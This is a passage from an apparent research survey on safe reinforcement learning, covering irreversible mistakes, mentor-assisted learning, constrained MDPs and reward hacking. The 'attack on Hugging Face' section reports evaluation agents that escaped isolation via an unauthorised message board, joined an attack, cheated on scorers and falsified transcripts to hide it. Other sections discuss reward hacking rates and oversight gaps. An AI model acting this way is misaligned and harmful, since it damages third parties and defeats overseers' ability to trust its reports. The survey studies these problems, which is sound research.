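Some of this loss is avoidable, because a solution can be hard to find but easy to check. PS2-RL trains its backup policy with ordinary deep learning and then simulates the escape from each state, so a poor backup policy reduces reward but not safety. This works when there is a single known model. If a policy has to be safe under every plausible model, checking it requires the same search for the worst case.

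The clearest open question for theorists is whether a polynomial-time algorithm exists under linear Bellman completeness when transitions are random and there are many actions. Existing hardness proofs show only that some problems in each class are hard, so a proof that also covered typical problems would be more relevant to practice.

Experiments could show how far gradient descent falls short in practice. Laidlaw and colleagues' 155 games and mazes would be a good place to start because their optimal policies are known and PPO failed to find one in 60 of them. Researchers could give a network of the same size the complete list of transitions for those 60 tasks and train it by gradient descent. If the network still failed to learn an optimal policy, the cause would be the optimisation or the network, not a lack of data. To study safety, researchers could build sets of plausible models small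 enough to search completely, and measure how often gradient search misses the worst model as the number of dimensions grows.

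## Can an agent learn safely when some mistakes cannot be undone?

Even an algorithm that needs few samples and little computing time learns partly by making mistakes. In the car example, an optimistic learner would try driving fast with a warm engine and burn it out. Most of the regret bounds in the earlier sections hold despite such mistakes because they concern episodic tasks, where the learner returns to the start after each episode, whatever it has done. Burning out the engine therefore loses at most one episode's reward.

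For tasks without episodes, theorists usually assume that the agent can reach any state from any other, which rules out traps. Others compare the agent only with the best policy from its current state. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, point out that an agent in a trap counts as a success by this standard, because no policy could do better from there.

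In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) adds that algorithms with low regret of this kind eventually enter every trap they encounter if they work in sufficiently general environments. This behavior is unacceptable for a spacecraft or a surgical robot.

### One choice between two worlds

Kosoy gives an example with two actions, a and b. In world 1, action a earns 1 per step, while b earns nothing and leads to a state where the reward is zero forever. In world 2, the actions are swapped. The learner doesn't know which world it is in.

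Suppose the agent's first action is a with probability p. Over T steps, its expected regret is at least (1 − p)T in world 1 and at least pT in world 2. These bounds add up to T, so in at least one world the expected regret is at least T/2, or 500,000 over a million steps. The first action always reveals which world the agent is in, but if that action was a mistake, the agent cannot undo it.

The same problem is trivial if the learner is reset after each episode. Over 1,000 episodes of 10 steps, it loses at most the first episode's reward, which is 10 out of a possible 10,000. Without resets, no algorithm, however much computing power it has, can do well in both worlds unless it has prior knowledge or help.

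### Why unlimited curiosity is fatal

Asymptotic optimality is a much weaker goal than low regret, but even it is dangerous. An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in every environment that a computer could simulate, it eventually does about as well as anyone could from its current position, whatever it has lost along the way. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove that such an agent will, with probability 1, either be destroyed or lose every recognisable opportunity to cause its own destruction. They call the second outcome incapacitation.

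They assume that the true environment contains no "heaven", meaning that no course of action leads to near-maximal reward forever. The argument then goes as follows:

1. Pick any behaviour, such as touching a bare wire. Imagine a second environment that is identical to the real one until the agent has touched a wire 100 times, and then gives maximal reward forever.
2. An agent that stops after 99 times can't tell the two environments apart. In the second one it would miss out on heaven, so it would not be asymptotically optimal.
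3. The same holds for any other number. The agent must therefore keep touching wires for as long as it keeps finding them.
4. If each attempt destroys the agent with a probability of at least ε, its chance of surviving n attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.001 and 10,000 attempts, that is about 0.005%.

The theorem gives no time limit. Its term "incapacitated" also covers some harmless cases, such as a robot vacuum cleaner that cleans perfectly in a house where nothing can damage it. Cohen and colleagues have more capable agents in mind, for which losing every means of self-destruction would be a severe restriction.

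The theorem doesn't apply to an agent that stops exploring when the likely gain is too small. Suppose one button pays 0.5 per step. A second button pays nothing until some unknown step and 1 per step from then on, but the agent thinks there is a 50% chance it will never pay. In Cohen and colleagues' version of this example, the discount factor is 0.9, and values are scaled so that pressing the first button forever is worth 0.5. Trying the second button at the start is worth about 0.59, so the agent should explore. If it tries the second button at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that the button never pays rises to 102/103. Another try is then worth at most 0.46, so the agent should stop exploring.

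Such an agent may miss a heaven, and it isn't necessarily safe either, because its first experiment could lead it into a trap. For example, if it considers Kosoy's two worlds equally likely, it picks the trap half the time.

### Safe actions and analogies

The simplest form of help is to tell the learner one safe action. This solves Kosoy's example, but it can prevent learning. Suppose the safe action earns only 0.1 per step, and the other action leads either to 1 per step forever or to nothing. A learner that takes no risks will never find out which.

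To learn more, the agent needs evidence about an action that it hasn't tried. Methods that expand outwards from a safe start get this evidence from nearby states. *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter, 2020) describes a method that gets it from states that may be far away but behave in the same way. Its example is a tightrope walker who practises a few feet above the ground before crossing between two tall buildings.

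The learner receives a function α that translates each outcome of one action into the matching outcome of another, and a limit Δ on how much their probabilities differ:

$$\sum_{s'}\big|P(s'|s,a)-P(\alpha(s')|\tilde s,\tilde a)\big|\le\Delta.$$

If a step has the same effect on both ropes, Δ is zero, and every practice step gives information about the high rope. The algorithm, ASE, makes an optimistic plan but follows it only after establishing that the plan avoids danger. Until then, it tries safe actions that are analogous to the uncertain ones.

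With high probability, ASE never takes a dangerous action, however long it runs. This is much stronger than a guarantee that the risk is small at each step, since a one-in-a-million risk per step gives a 63% chance of at least one dangerous action over a million steps. The number of steps at which ASE does noticeably worse than the best safe policy is polynomial in the size of the problem.

The designer has to supply the analogies, a safe region to start in, and the reward of every action in every state, with negative rewards marking immediate danger. The agent still has to learn which harmless-looking actions lead to danger later. Roderick and colleagues compare ASE only with policies that can always return to the starting region, so it would never go somewhere it couldn't return from, even if that place were better. The number of states must be finite, and the bound grows with it.

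The bound also grows as the rarest possible outcome becomes rarer. If a step causes a fall once in 10,000 times, 1,000 practice steps will usually include no falls.

### Asking for safety labels

A person can also tell the learner which actions are safe. *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Bennett, Misra and Kallus, 2022) gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that can ask its owner, between episodes, whether a particular action would be safe in a situation the robot has already seen. The owner answers yes or no.

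The SABRE algorithm keeps every candidate safety rule that agrees with the answers so far, and takes only actions that all of these rules allow. Suppose the unknown rule is a maximum height for door sills, and the owner has said that 10 mm is safe and 30 mm is not. The robot doesn't cross sills between these heights, but it looks for them so that it can ask the owner about them, and each answer narrows the range. If it always finds a sill near the middle of the range, ten answers reduce the uncertainty from 20 mm to about 0.02 mm.

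SABRE can use any learning algorithm that has a suitable guarantee. It first rewards that algorithm for reaching states where the candidate rules disagree, while allowing only policies that are certain to be safe. Once it has enough labels, it switches to the real reward. The number of labels grows only with log(1/ε), where ε is the allowed error, while the number of episodes grows at least as fast as 1/ε.

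This approach extends to very large state spaces with a simple hidden structure. For example, Bennett and colleagues cover problems whose transitions pass through d hidden categories. With d = 10, 10 actions, a horizon of 10 and an error of 0.1, the bounds are about 10¹⁹ episodes but only about 20,000 labels. Both figures omit constants, logarithms of other quantities, and the same factor for the complexity of the safety rules.

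In a small simulation with 21 hidden states, SABRE took no unsafe actions in 7,000 episodes and learned a nearly optimal policy. It requested labels for about 0.2% of the state-action pairs it encountered. PPO without any safety rule reached a similar reward but took many unsafe actions during training.

SABRE's safety is certain, not just highly probable, but only if the candidate rules include the right one. SABRE also needs resets and a policy that is safe in every state. "Don't move" may be such a policy for a vacuum cleaner, but an aircraft has no equivalent. If an action leads to a trap ten steps later, the owner has to foresee the trap when labelling the action.

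### Asking a mentor to act

A mentor shows the learner what to do instead of judging its proposals, as a labeller does. Cohen and colleagues point out that people may avoid some dangerous sequences of actions only because the sequences are complicated and unfamiliar, without being able to recognise the danger. Copying a mentor could then protect the learner, whereas a labeller might approve a fatal action.

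One question is enough to solve Kosoy's two-world problem. The advisor takes the safe action, which reveals the world, and the learner can manage alone from then on. Kosoy extends this idea to any finite list of hypotheses, each of which describes both the environment and the advisor's behaviour:

1. At regular intervals, the learner draws a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and plans the best policy for it.
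2. It takes the planned action only if the advisor might also take that action under every hypothesis still on the list. Otherwise, it lets the advisor act.
3. It updates its beliefs after each step and removes hypotheses that have become too unlikely.

The advisor must never enter a trap and must take the best action with at least some small probability. It may otherwise choose at random among safe actions, so the learner can eventually perform far better than its advisor.

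If the discount factor gives an effective horizon of T steps, the bound on regret grows like T^(3/4) and the bound on the number of questions like T^(1/4). Both also grow with about the 1.5th power of the number of hypotheses. For T = 10⁸, the horizon terms alone give a loss of 10⁶, or 1% of the maximum, and 100 questions. With 100 hypotheses, both bounds are about 1,000 times larger, so the regret bound is below the maximum possible loss only for horizons beyond about 10¹² steps.

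Plaut and colleagues describe Kosoy's bound as linear in the number of states. Kosoy's theorem gives the bound in terms of the number of hypotheses, though it assumes finitely many states. Under either description, the bound doesn't scale to a class of 2¹⁰⁰ models.

### Mentors in general environments

Cohen and colleagues drop the assumption of a finite list of environments. Their agent, Mentee, considers every computable environment and defers to its mentor more often when it expects to learn more by doing so. They prove that the probability of deferring falls to zero and that Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor, but they give no rate.

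An approximate version of Mentee was tested on a 10-by-10 grid where each cell had a 20% chance of containing a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 simulations, Mentee did better than both the mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, and it deferred to the mentor in about 7% of its steps. But only its exploration is safe, because a bad generalisation could still lead Mentee into a trap when it acts on its own beliefs.

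*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) addresses this gap with an agent that acts on pessimistic predictions. The agent avoids causing any event of a given complexity that has never happened before, with a probability as high as the designer likes. Nobody has to define which events are bad, and the agent still at least matches its mentor's performance. However, the guarantee applies to good events as well as bad ones, so the agent would avoid causing a new cure as well as a new accident. The method is also tractable only for very simple classes of models.

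### How many questions are enough?

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proves that even with a perfect mentor, a learner can cause a catastrophe by asking for help too rarely. If the share of steps on which it asks falls to zero, a catastrophe is almost certain in the worst case.

In one version of the construction, situations lie on a line divided into 10,000 sections, and the safe action in each section is independent of the others. A wrong action causes a catastrophe with probability 0.000025 on average and at most 0.00005. A learner that asks 100 questions in a million steps must guess in at least 99% of the sections. It makes about 495,000 mistakes, so its chance of surviving is about four in a million, whereas the mentor would have been certain to survive.

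The way around this is to assume that the mentor's policy comes from a known class that is simple enough to learn. Plaut and colleagues also assume local generalization, which means that an action the mentor would take in one situation is almost as safe in a similar one. For example, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray usually carry similar risks. In 2024 they could guarantee only that the learner avoids catastrophe. The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues extends this to earning reward in an MDP with traps, no resets and infinitely many states. At each step, its algorithm does the following:

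1. It predicts what the mentor would do by a weighted vote among candidate policies.
2. It looks for a similar state in which the mentor took that action. If none is within a distance ε, it asks the mentor and copies the answer.
3. Otherwise, it takes the predicted action. Occasionally it also asks the mentor anyway, and reduces the weight of candidates that were wrong.

If the state has n dimensions and the task lasts T steps, the paper sets ε to T^(−1/(n+1)). Leaving out constants and logarithms, the learner then makes about T^(1/(2n+2)) mistakes. Each mistake happens close to a familiar state and therefore adds a risk of at most about ε. The total extra risk is

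$$T^{\frac{1}{2n+2}}\times T^{-\frac{1}{n+1}} = T^{-\frac{1}{2n+2}}.$$

A catastrophe can reduce total reward by at most T, so regret is at most about T × T^(−1/(2n+2)), which grows more slowly than T. The number of questions grows at the same rate as this bound.

With two dimensions and 10¹² steps, the learner makes about 100 mistakes at a distance of at most 0.0001, for a total extra risk of 1%. It asks a question on 1% of the steps, but that is about 10¹⁰ questions, far too many for a human mentor. With ten dimensions, it takes 10⁴⁴ steps for that share to fall to 1%.

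| Method | Growth in the number of questions | State space | Resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASE, analogies | None | Finite | No |
| SABRE, safety labels | log(1/ε) for a final error of ε | Very large, with simple hidden structure | Yes |
| Kosoy, advisor | T^(1/4) | Finite, with a finite list of hypotheses | No |
| Mentee, mentor | Slower than T, no rate given | Any computable environment | No |
| Plaut and colleagues (2024), catastrophe only | T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) | Infinite, n dimensions | No |
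| Plaut and colleagues (2025), catastrophe and reward | T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) | Infinite, n dimensions | No |

Some of these results cover large state spaces, but without resets the number of questions suffers from the curse of dimensionality. A better description of the state could reduce n. The algorithm doesn't need to know this description, but it must measure distances in it exactly. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has. They don't consider their algorithm ready for practical use, partly because the list of candidate policies takes too long to compute.

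The 2024 and 2025 guarantees only ensure that the learner comes close to the mentor's performance, so it also inherits the mentor's weaknesses. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better not to use AI in applications where no mentor is almost always safe.

### Does simulation avoid the problem?

One option is to let the learner make its fatal mistakes in a simulator. Resetting the simulator makes learning more efficient and lets the learner recover from any trap that the simulator reproduces.

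But suppose that, in the car example, the designers forgot that a warm engine can burn out. In their simulator, driving fast all the time is worth 20, so the learner will choose that policy. In reality it is worth about 5.3 and destroys the engine. More simulated training can't correct the mistake, because the engine never burns out in the simulator. Since that training maximises simulated reward, it also steers the learner towards actions whose dangers the simulator leaves out.

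Kosoy therefore limits the case for learning with an advisor to tasks whose details a simulator can't fully reproduce. Plaut and colleagues expect any sufficiently general agent to face such tasks, because it will eventually meet situations that its training didn't cover. Simulation may remove nearly all the danger for a machine with a narrow job in a well-understood setting, but a general agent will still face some of that danger after deployment.

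With a real robot, a person can sometimes do the reset. In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) train simulated robots to detect and avoid states they can't leave on their own, such as when an object has fallen off the table. If the robot enters such a state anyway, it asks for help. Their method needed less data and fewer interventions than earlier ones. But these states are irreversible only for the robot, since a person can pick the object up. The robot also learns about them partly by getting stuck, which would be unacceptable if it were handling a patient and a mistake could injure them.

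Cohen and colleagues compare safe training to childhood. Parents try to arrange a child's surroundings so that a mistake may break an arm but not a neck, until the child can judge which unfamiliar things are too dangerous to try. Similarly, simulation could teach a learner what most dangers look like, and a mentor could help with the rest. The 2025 paper supports this combination, suggesting that data collected beforehand could greatly reduce the number of questions the learner asks the mentor.

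### What would settle the dispute

The most useful theoretical result would combine the strengths of SABRE and the 2025 algorithm by handling a large state space with few questions and no resets. The number of labels SABRE needs grows with the logarithm of the desired precision because its candidate rules are structured so that each answer rules out many of them. If a similar structure let a learner without resets ask only polynomially many questions in n, a human mentor might be able to answer them. A proof that this is impossible, even for mentors with simple policies, would mean that general agents need either constant supervision or much more prior knowledge.

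To test this in practice, researchers could build environments with many kinds of traps and train agents in a simulator that omits some of those kinds. Each trained agent would then get a single life in the full environment, with a mentor available. The researchers would record how often agents fall into the omitted traps and how many questions they ask the mentor, then repeat the test with more dimensions and more omitted traps.

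The results would depend mainly on whether the agent recognizes an unfamiliar situation before it acts. If it misses one dangerous situation in 100, and each miss is fatal, its chance of surviving 1,000 dangerous situations is about 0.004%. The case for relying on simulation and scale would be strong if more varied training steadily lowered the miss rate while keeping the number of questions to the mentor manageable. But if new kinds of traps kept looking familiar despite varied training, neither simulation nor a mentor would be enough, because the agent wouldn't know when to ask for help.

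## Does meeting a stated constraint make behaviour safe?

Sceptics argue that an agent may behave unsafely even if it always recognises danger in time and never exceeds its cost budget, including while it learns. They say the cost signal is bound to be wrong somewhere, whether somebody wrote it or learned it from data. The theorems about constrained MDPs, safe exploration and filters take the constraint as given. In the car example, the cost stopped accumulating once the engine burned out, so the lowest-cost policy from a warm start was to destroy the engine.

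A weak learner may never come across a flaw in the constraint, but a stronger one tries more policies and keeps whichever earns the most reward within the budget, even if that policy does harm the signal misses. If the sceptics are right, faster learning and better planning make a flawed constraint more dangerous.

### A robot that drives backwards

Take a warehouse robot with a collision sensor on its front bumper and none at the back. Its owner allows an average of one measured collision per shift. The robot can drive in three ways:

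| Way of driving | Deliveries per shift | Measured collisions | Actual collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Fast, forwards | 20 | 4 | 4 |
| Fast, in reverse | 18 | 0 | 6 |

At first the robot knows only how to drive forwards. Its best policy within the budget is to drive fast in a quarter of its shifts, which gives an average of 12.5 deliveries, with measured and actual collisions both averaging 1. After it discovers reversing, its best policy is to drive fast forwards in a quarter of its shifts and fast in reverse in the rest. Deliveries rise to 18.5 and measured collisions stay at 1, but actual collisions rise to 5.5.

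The robot still satisfies strict feasibility, and its reward is exactly what the owner wants. It reverses because reversing helps it make deliveries and the sensor doesn't detect the harm.

### When a proxy can be hacked

Researchers call this reward hacking. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Write J₁ and J₂ for a policy's expected total under two reward functions, a proxy and the true one. The pair is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ with

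$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi').$$

A cost is a negative reward, so the definition applies to the warehouse robot. When the robot switches from moving fast forwards to moving fast in reverse, its measured cost falls from 4 to 0, but its actual cost rises from 4 to 6.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate the definition with a cleaning robot and three equally important rooms. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the robot prefers cleaning the attic alone to cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, which is worth twice as much. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom, no choice of rooms produces such a reversal, but random policies allow reversals again. Cleaning the attic one day in ten scores 0.1 on this proxy and cleaning only the kitchen every day scores 0, although their true values are 0.1 and 1.

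This is an instance of their main theorem. Over the set of all policies, including random ones, a pair of reward functions is unhackable only if the two functions rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. This is because expected reward is linear in how often a policy takes each action in each state. If two linear functions point in different directions, some small change of policy raises one and lowers the other. The result still holds when only near-optimal policies are considered, because small changes in every direction are still possible. For any finite list of policies that behave differently, however, useful unhackable proxies exist.

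Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict, since a hackable proxy may never lead to hacking in practice. They also name constrained reinforcement learning as one possible alternative to maximising a reward. A constraint has an advantage because it doesn't have to rank policies correctly. The measured cost only has to be at least as high as the actual cost for any policy the learner might choose. Every policy that keeps the measured cost within budget then keeps the actual cost within budget too. The bumper sensor stops meeting this condition once the robot learns to reverse, because it doesn't detect collisions at the back.

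### Early evidence on capability

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt tested whether stronger agents exploit such gaps more in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022). They wrote nine flawed proxy rewards for four simulated tasks: traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and an Atari game. In most tests, they varied the size of the agent's neural network and compared the proxy reward with the true one.

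In one traffic task, the designers wanted short commutes but used high average speed as the proxy reward. Small networks learned to merge a car onto a busy highway. Larger ones stopped the car on the ramp so that nobody on the highway had to slow down. For example, if 20 cars drive at 18 m/s after a merge, their average speed is 18 m/s. If one car stays on the ramp and never finishes its commute while the other 19 drive at 20 m/s, the average rises to 19 m/s.

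By their count, the true reward fell with five of the nine proxies. In four of these cases the behaviour changed abruptly at some level of capability, so testing weaker agents would not have revealed the problem. The true reward fell with four of the five proxies that measured a different quantity or only part of the system, but with only one of the four that gave the right quantities the wrong weights. The sample is small, but it suggests that leaving a harm out of the proxy is worse than weighting it badly.

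Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied language models. Human labels are expensive, so a large "gold" reward model took the place of people. It labelled pairs of answers, smaller proxy models learned from the labels, and the language model was optimised against a proxy. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised and the original language model. If the system draws n answers and picks the one the proxy likes best, the gold reward follows

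$$R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d).$$

With α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, the gold reward peaks at 1.25 when the system picks the best of about 1,400 answers. Picking the best of 24 million would lower it to 0.8 while raising the proxy score. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data for up to 1,000 answers and confirmed it for up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, log d replaces d inside the brackets. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model.

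Larger proxies and more data delayed the decline. The gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence for language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, so the larger model did not over-optimise more. This is evidence against the simplest version of the sceptics' argument, that any increase in capability widens the gap, but the comparison covers only two sizes.

### Reward hacking in recent models

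Rates of reward hacking vary widely among models from 2025 and 2026. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), which tests agents that use tools, exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. *SpecBench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 hacked 84% of the time on Kernel-Bench, a set of long coding tasks. The difference between Claude Opus 4.5's two rates shows how much hacking depends on the opportunities a task offers. *SpecBench* also found that the gap between the proxy score and real performance widened as agents got more steps.

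*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review, warns against pooling such rates or inferring from them that larger models hack more. It considers a comparison within one model family more suggestive, although that comparison covers only two models. DeepSeek-V3 had an exploit rate of 0.6%, while R1-Zero, the version trained with reinforcement learning, had the 13.9% rate mentioned above.

*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) examined five sets of agent tasks. Among models released before GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, newer ones had more violations, with some exceptions. The paper presents this trend as a description of its results, not a property of the models, because the configurations differed and some tasks were easier to exploit. It also counts a task as a violation if any attempt at it involved one, so if each attempt had a 2% chance of a violation, a task with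 five attempts would be counted almost 10% of the time.

Reward hacking is common in some settings and appears to increase with more reinforcement learning and longer tasks. Nobody has yet separated the effect of capability from the effect of the tasks.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in a cybersecurity evaluation that was supposed to keep them isolated from one another. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated their behaviour with Redwood Research. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents communicated on an unauthorised message board and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks and were looking for a way to pass anyway. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to want to understand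 how the automated scorer worked, whereas Fortune (2026) had reported in July that they wanted answers to the test. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they were operating under reduced safeguards.

The incident doesn't test the theorems about constrained MDPs, which assume that the cost is a fixed function of states and actions and that the learner can't interfere with it. Here the isolation was a technical barrier with gaps, the limits of the task were an instruction, and neither was a cost budget enforced by an algorithm.

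It does show that agents may tamper with the measurement itself. The agents wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts to check for cheating. They cheated anyway and researched how to falsify the transcripts to hide it. METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. A cost computed from such records could be too low, even if it were perfectly defined.

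The incident is weak evidence of how often this happens, because the agents on the message board were a small minority, many of them had no legitimate way to succeed, and METR had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable. OpenAI treated the problem as more than a security failure. The plan of action in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* includes changes to reinforcement learning as well as better isolation and monitoring.

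### Learning the constraint from people

Designers who can't write down a correct cost may be able to learn one. Safe RLHF, for instance, learns it from people's judgements of harmful answers. Demonstrations are another source, but they are ambiguous. If skilled drivers never reverse through the warehouse, their driving doesn't show whether reversing is dangerous or merely slower. A learner that copies them is safe in either case, though it may miss faster routes.

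Comparisons provide more information than expert demonstrations because people can compare behaviours that no expert would choose. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), Zhu and colleagues in 2023 proved the first sample bounds for learning from comparisons, for rewards that are linear in known features. A policy trained on the best-fitting reward can fail, but one trained on a pessimistic estimate succeeds if the data cover the relevant behaviour. A pessimistic estimate of a cost is, with high probability, at least as high as the actual cost, so if the estimate is within budget, the actual cost very likely is too.

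Aouad and colleagues also ask how much improvement M comparisons can support. In their model, the true rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all answers is relevant to a given prompt. For any policy within a KL budget K, the average gain over the original policy is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

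M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The learner has no information about the others, so it can do no better than pick the best of the relevant ones. The best of N normal draws is about σ√(2 log N) above the average, which gives the second term.

With p = 0.01 and 300,000 comparisons, the gain is at most about 4.2σ, and raising the KL budget above roughly 9 adds only the risk of over-optimisation. Doubling the data raises the limit on the gain by only about 4%, and doubling that limit would take more than 10¹⁶ comparisons. The predicted dependence on the amount of data fitted well in experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of up to 4 billion parameters.

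The bound doesn't depend on the number of possible answers, so this reply still works in a large state space, at least in terms of how much data it needs. But the bound concerns average reward, and a normal distribution makes extreme disasters almost impossible. It also assumes that the comparisons reflect the true reward. If staff judge the warehouse robot by video from its front camera, they will never see it hit anything while reversing, and more comparisons would make the learner more confident in the wrong cost.

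### Penalising unfamiliar behaviour

Another reply is to keep the learner close to behaviour that people have already observed. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking relative to a reference policy, such as the one in use before training. The proxy reward must be correlated with the true reward on the states and actions that this policy visits. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates the definition to say that hacking is possible if the policy that maximises the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. The 2025 paper proves that, under its assumptions, its method of repairing a proxy with feedback rules this out.

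A short calculation shows why staying close helps. Scale the proxy R̃ and the true reward R so that each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy, and let ρ be their correlation. Then any policy π satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[R]\ \ge\ \rho\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[\tilde R]-\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}.$$

Here χ² measures how much the two policies differ in how often they visit each state-action pair. It equals the average squared ratio of their visit frequencies under the reference policy, minus 1. The last term limits how much the policy can lose through the part of the true reward that the proxy doesn't capture.

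Suppose ρ = 0.8 and a new policy raises the proxy by 2. If χ² is 4, the true reward rises by at least 0.4. If χ² is 9, it could fall by as much as 0.2. For a warehouse robot that used to reverse 0.1% of the time and now reverses 75% of the time, χ² is at least about 560, and the last term is at least 14. A penalty this large would rule out reversing whether or not it was harmful.

Visit ratios are hard to estimate in a large state space. Developers of language models therefore usually penalise the KL divergence of the model's outputs, which they can compute directly. KL divergence is not very sensitive to rare events. Raising the probability of a harmful action from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 produces a KL divergence of only about 0.04, but a χ² divergence of about 1. Gao and colleagues warn that small, well-targeted changes could alter behaviour substantially with little KL divergence. In their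 experiments, a KL penalty worked no better than stopping the training early, although they suspect this result depends on the settings.

### Stopping before the true reward falls

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) work out when to stop training on a proxy reward. They represent each policy by its occupancy measure, the vector of discounted visits to every state-action pair. The possible vectors form a region with flat faces, and a reward function is a direction in that space. Training moves the policy in the proxy's direction until it hits a face, then continues along the face. Each new face turns the path further from the proxy's direction, and eventually further training may lower the true reward.

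Suppose the designer knows that the true reward lies within an angle θ of the proxy. A training step certainly doesn't reduce the true reward as long as the angle between the step and the proxy is at most 90° − θ. In terms of proxy reward, training should stop when

$$\frac{\text{gain in proxy reward}}{\text{distance moved}}\ <\ \sin(\theta)\,\|R_{\text{proxy}}\|,$$

where the right-hand side uses only the part of the proxy that affects the ranking of policies. With θ = 30°, training continues as long as each step gains at least half of the largest possible amount per unit of distance.

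Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule on grids, trees and random MDPs with at most about a thousand states. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases without the rule, and in none with it. But the rule stops as soon as any reward within the angle could fall, even if the true reward is still rising. On average it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment.

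The guarantee is hard to extend to large problems. The exact procedure needs the whole region of occupancy measures, and the number of deterministic policies that define this region grows exponentially with the number of states. Karwowski and colleagues suggest approximating a policy's occupancy measure from sample runs, but this may take substantial resources and give noisy estimates.

The angle between the proxy and the true reward is an even bigger obstacle. Suppose a proxy gives a reward of 1 or −1 to each of a million state-action pairs, and the true reward is the same except at one pair, where a disaster gives −100. The angle is then only about 6°. A designer who checks 1,000 random pairs has a 99.9% chance of missing the disaster and concluding that the angle is zero. If the assumed angle is too small, the rule may give no more protection than ordinary training.

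### Limits on simple physical quantities

Engineers can reply that the warehouse robot needed a better constraint, not a better learning method. A speed limit that applies in both directions would have prevented fast reversing, whatever the robot learned later. There are few ways to get such a limit wrong, and a safety filter can enforce it by checking a few variables, even if the learner's input is camera images. Of the four replies, this one works best for a large state space.

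However, a simple physical quantity is not enough on its own. In Pan and colleagues' traffic task, rewarding the agent for average speed led to a sudden fall in true reward, and so did rewarding it for speed measured only near the merge. A limit on what the machine can do leaves less room for exploitation than a score to maximise, because the agent gains nothing by being further below the limit.

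The limit also protects only against harms that depend on the quantity it restricts. A slow robot, for example, can still block a fire exit. For software agents, isolation from other systems is the closest equivalent to a physical limit, and the July incident shows that capable agents may look for gaps in it. The proposal for guaranteed safe AI would cover more kinds of harm, but somebody would have to define them formally, which brings back the original problem.

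### Rare errors in an average

Even when the cost is specified correctly, a constraint on its average can miss a rare catastrophe. Suppose an accident has a cost of 10 million and happens once in a million episodes. It adds 10 to the expected cost, so a budget of 1 would forbid it. But after 100,000 episodes, a learner has about a 90% chance of never having seen the accident, in which case it would estimate that added cost as zero. Estimating the average to within 1 takes on the order of 10⁸ episodes.

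The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) treats this as an open problem. Its alignment research agenda *Learning Theory* notes that training on fresh data during use can reduce the mismatch between training and deployment, but gives only an average-case regret bound, so single errors could still occur. Some methods for overseeing advanced systems promise honest behaviour in all but a fraction ε of cases. AISI asks how to restrict what a system can do in those remaining cases, and whether the system could screen candidate actions before taking any of them.

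The failures may also follow a pattern. UK AISI's *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning* points out that research on oversight typically aims at settings where no single failure is catastrophic. Many tasks, such as writing a program, have several correct solutions, and a misaligned system could consistently choose those that make later harm easier. Each choice would pass inspection, so a bound on the number of errors would not rule out this pattern.

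According to the same agenda, developers probably can't solve the problem by repairing each exploit they find, because the ones that are harder to detect would remain. Suppose a training environment has 100 obvious exploits and 100 subtle ones, and developers find 90% of the obvious ones and 10% of the subtle ones. After one round of repairs, 100 exploits remain, 90 of them subtle. If the detection rates stay the same, developers will find 18% of the remaining exploits in the next round, compared with 50% in the first.

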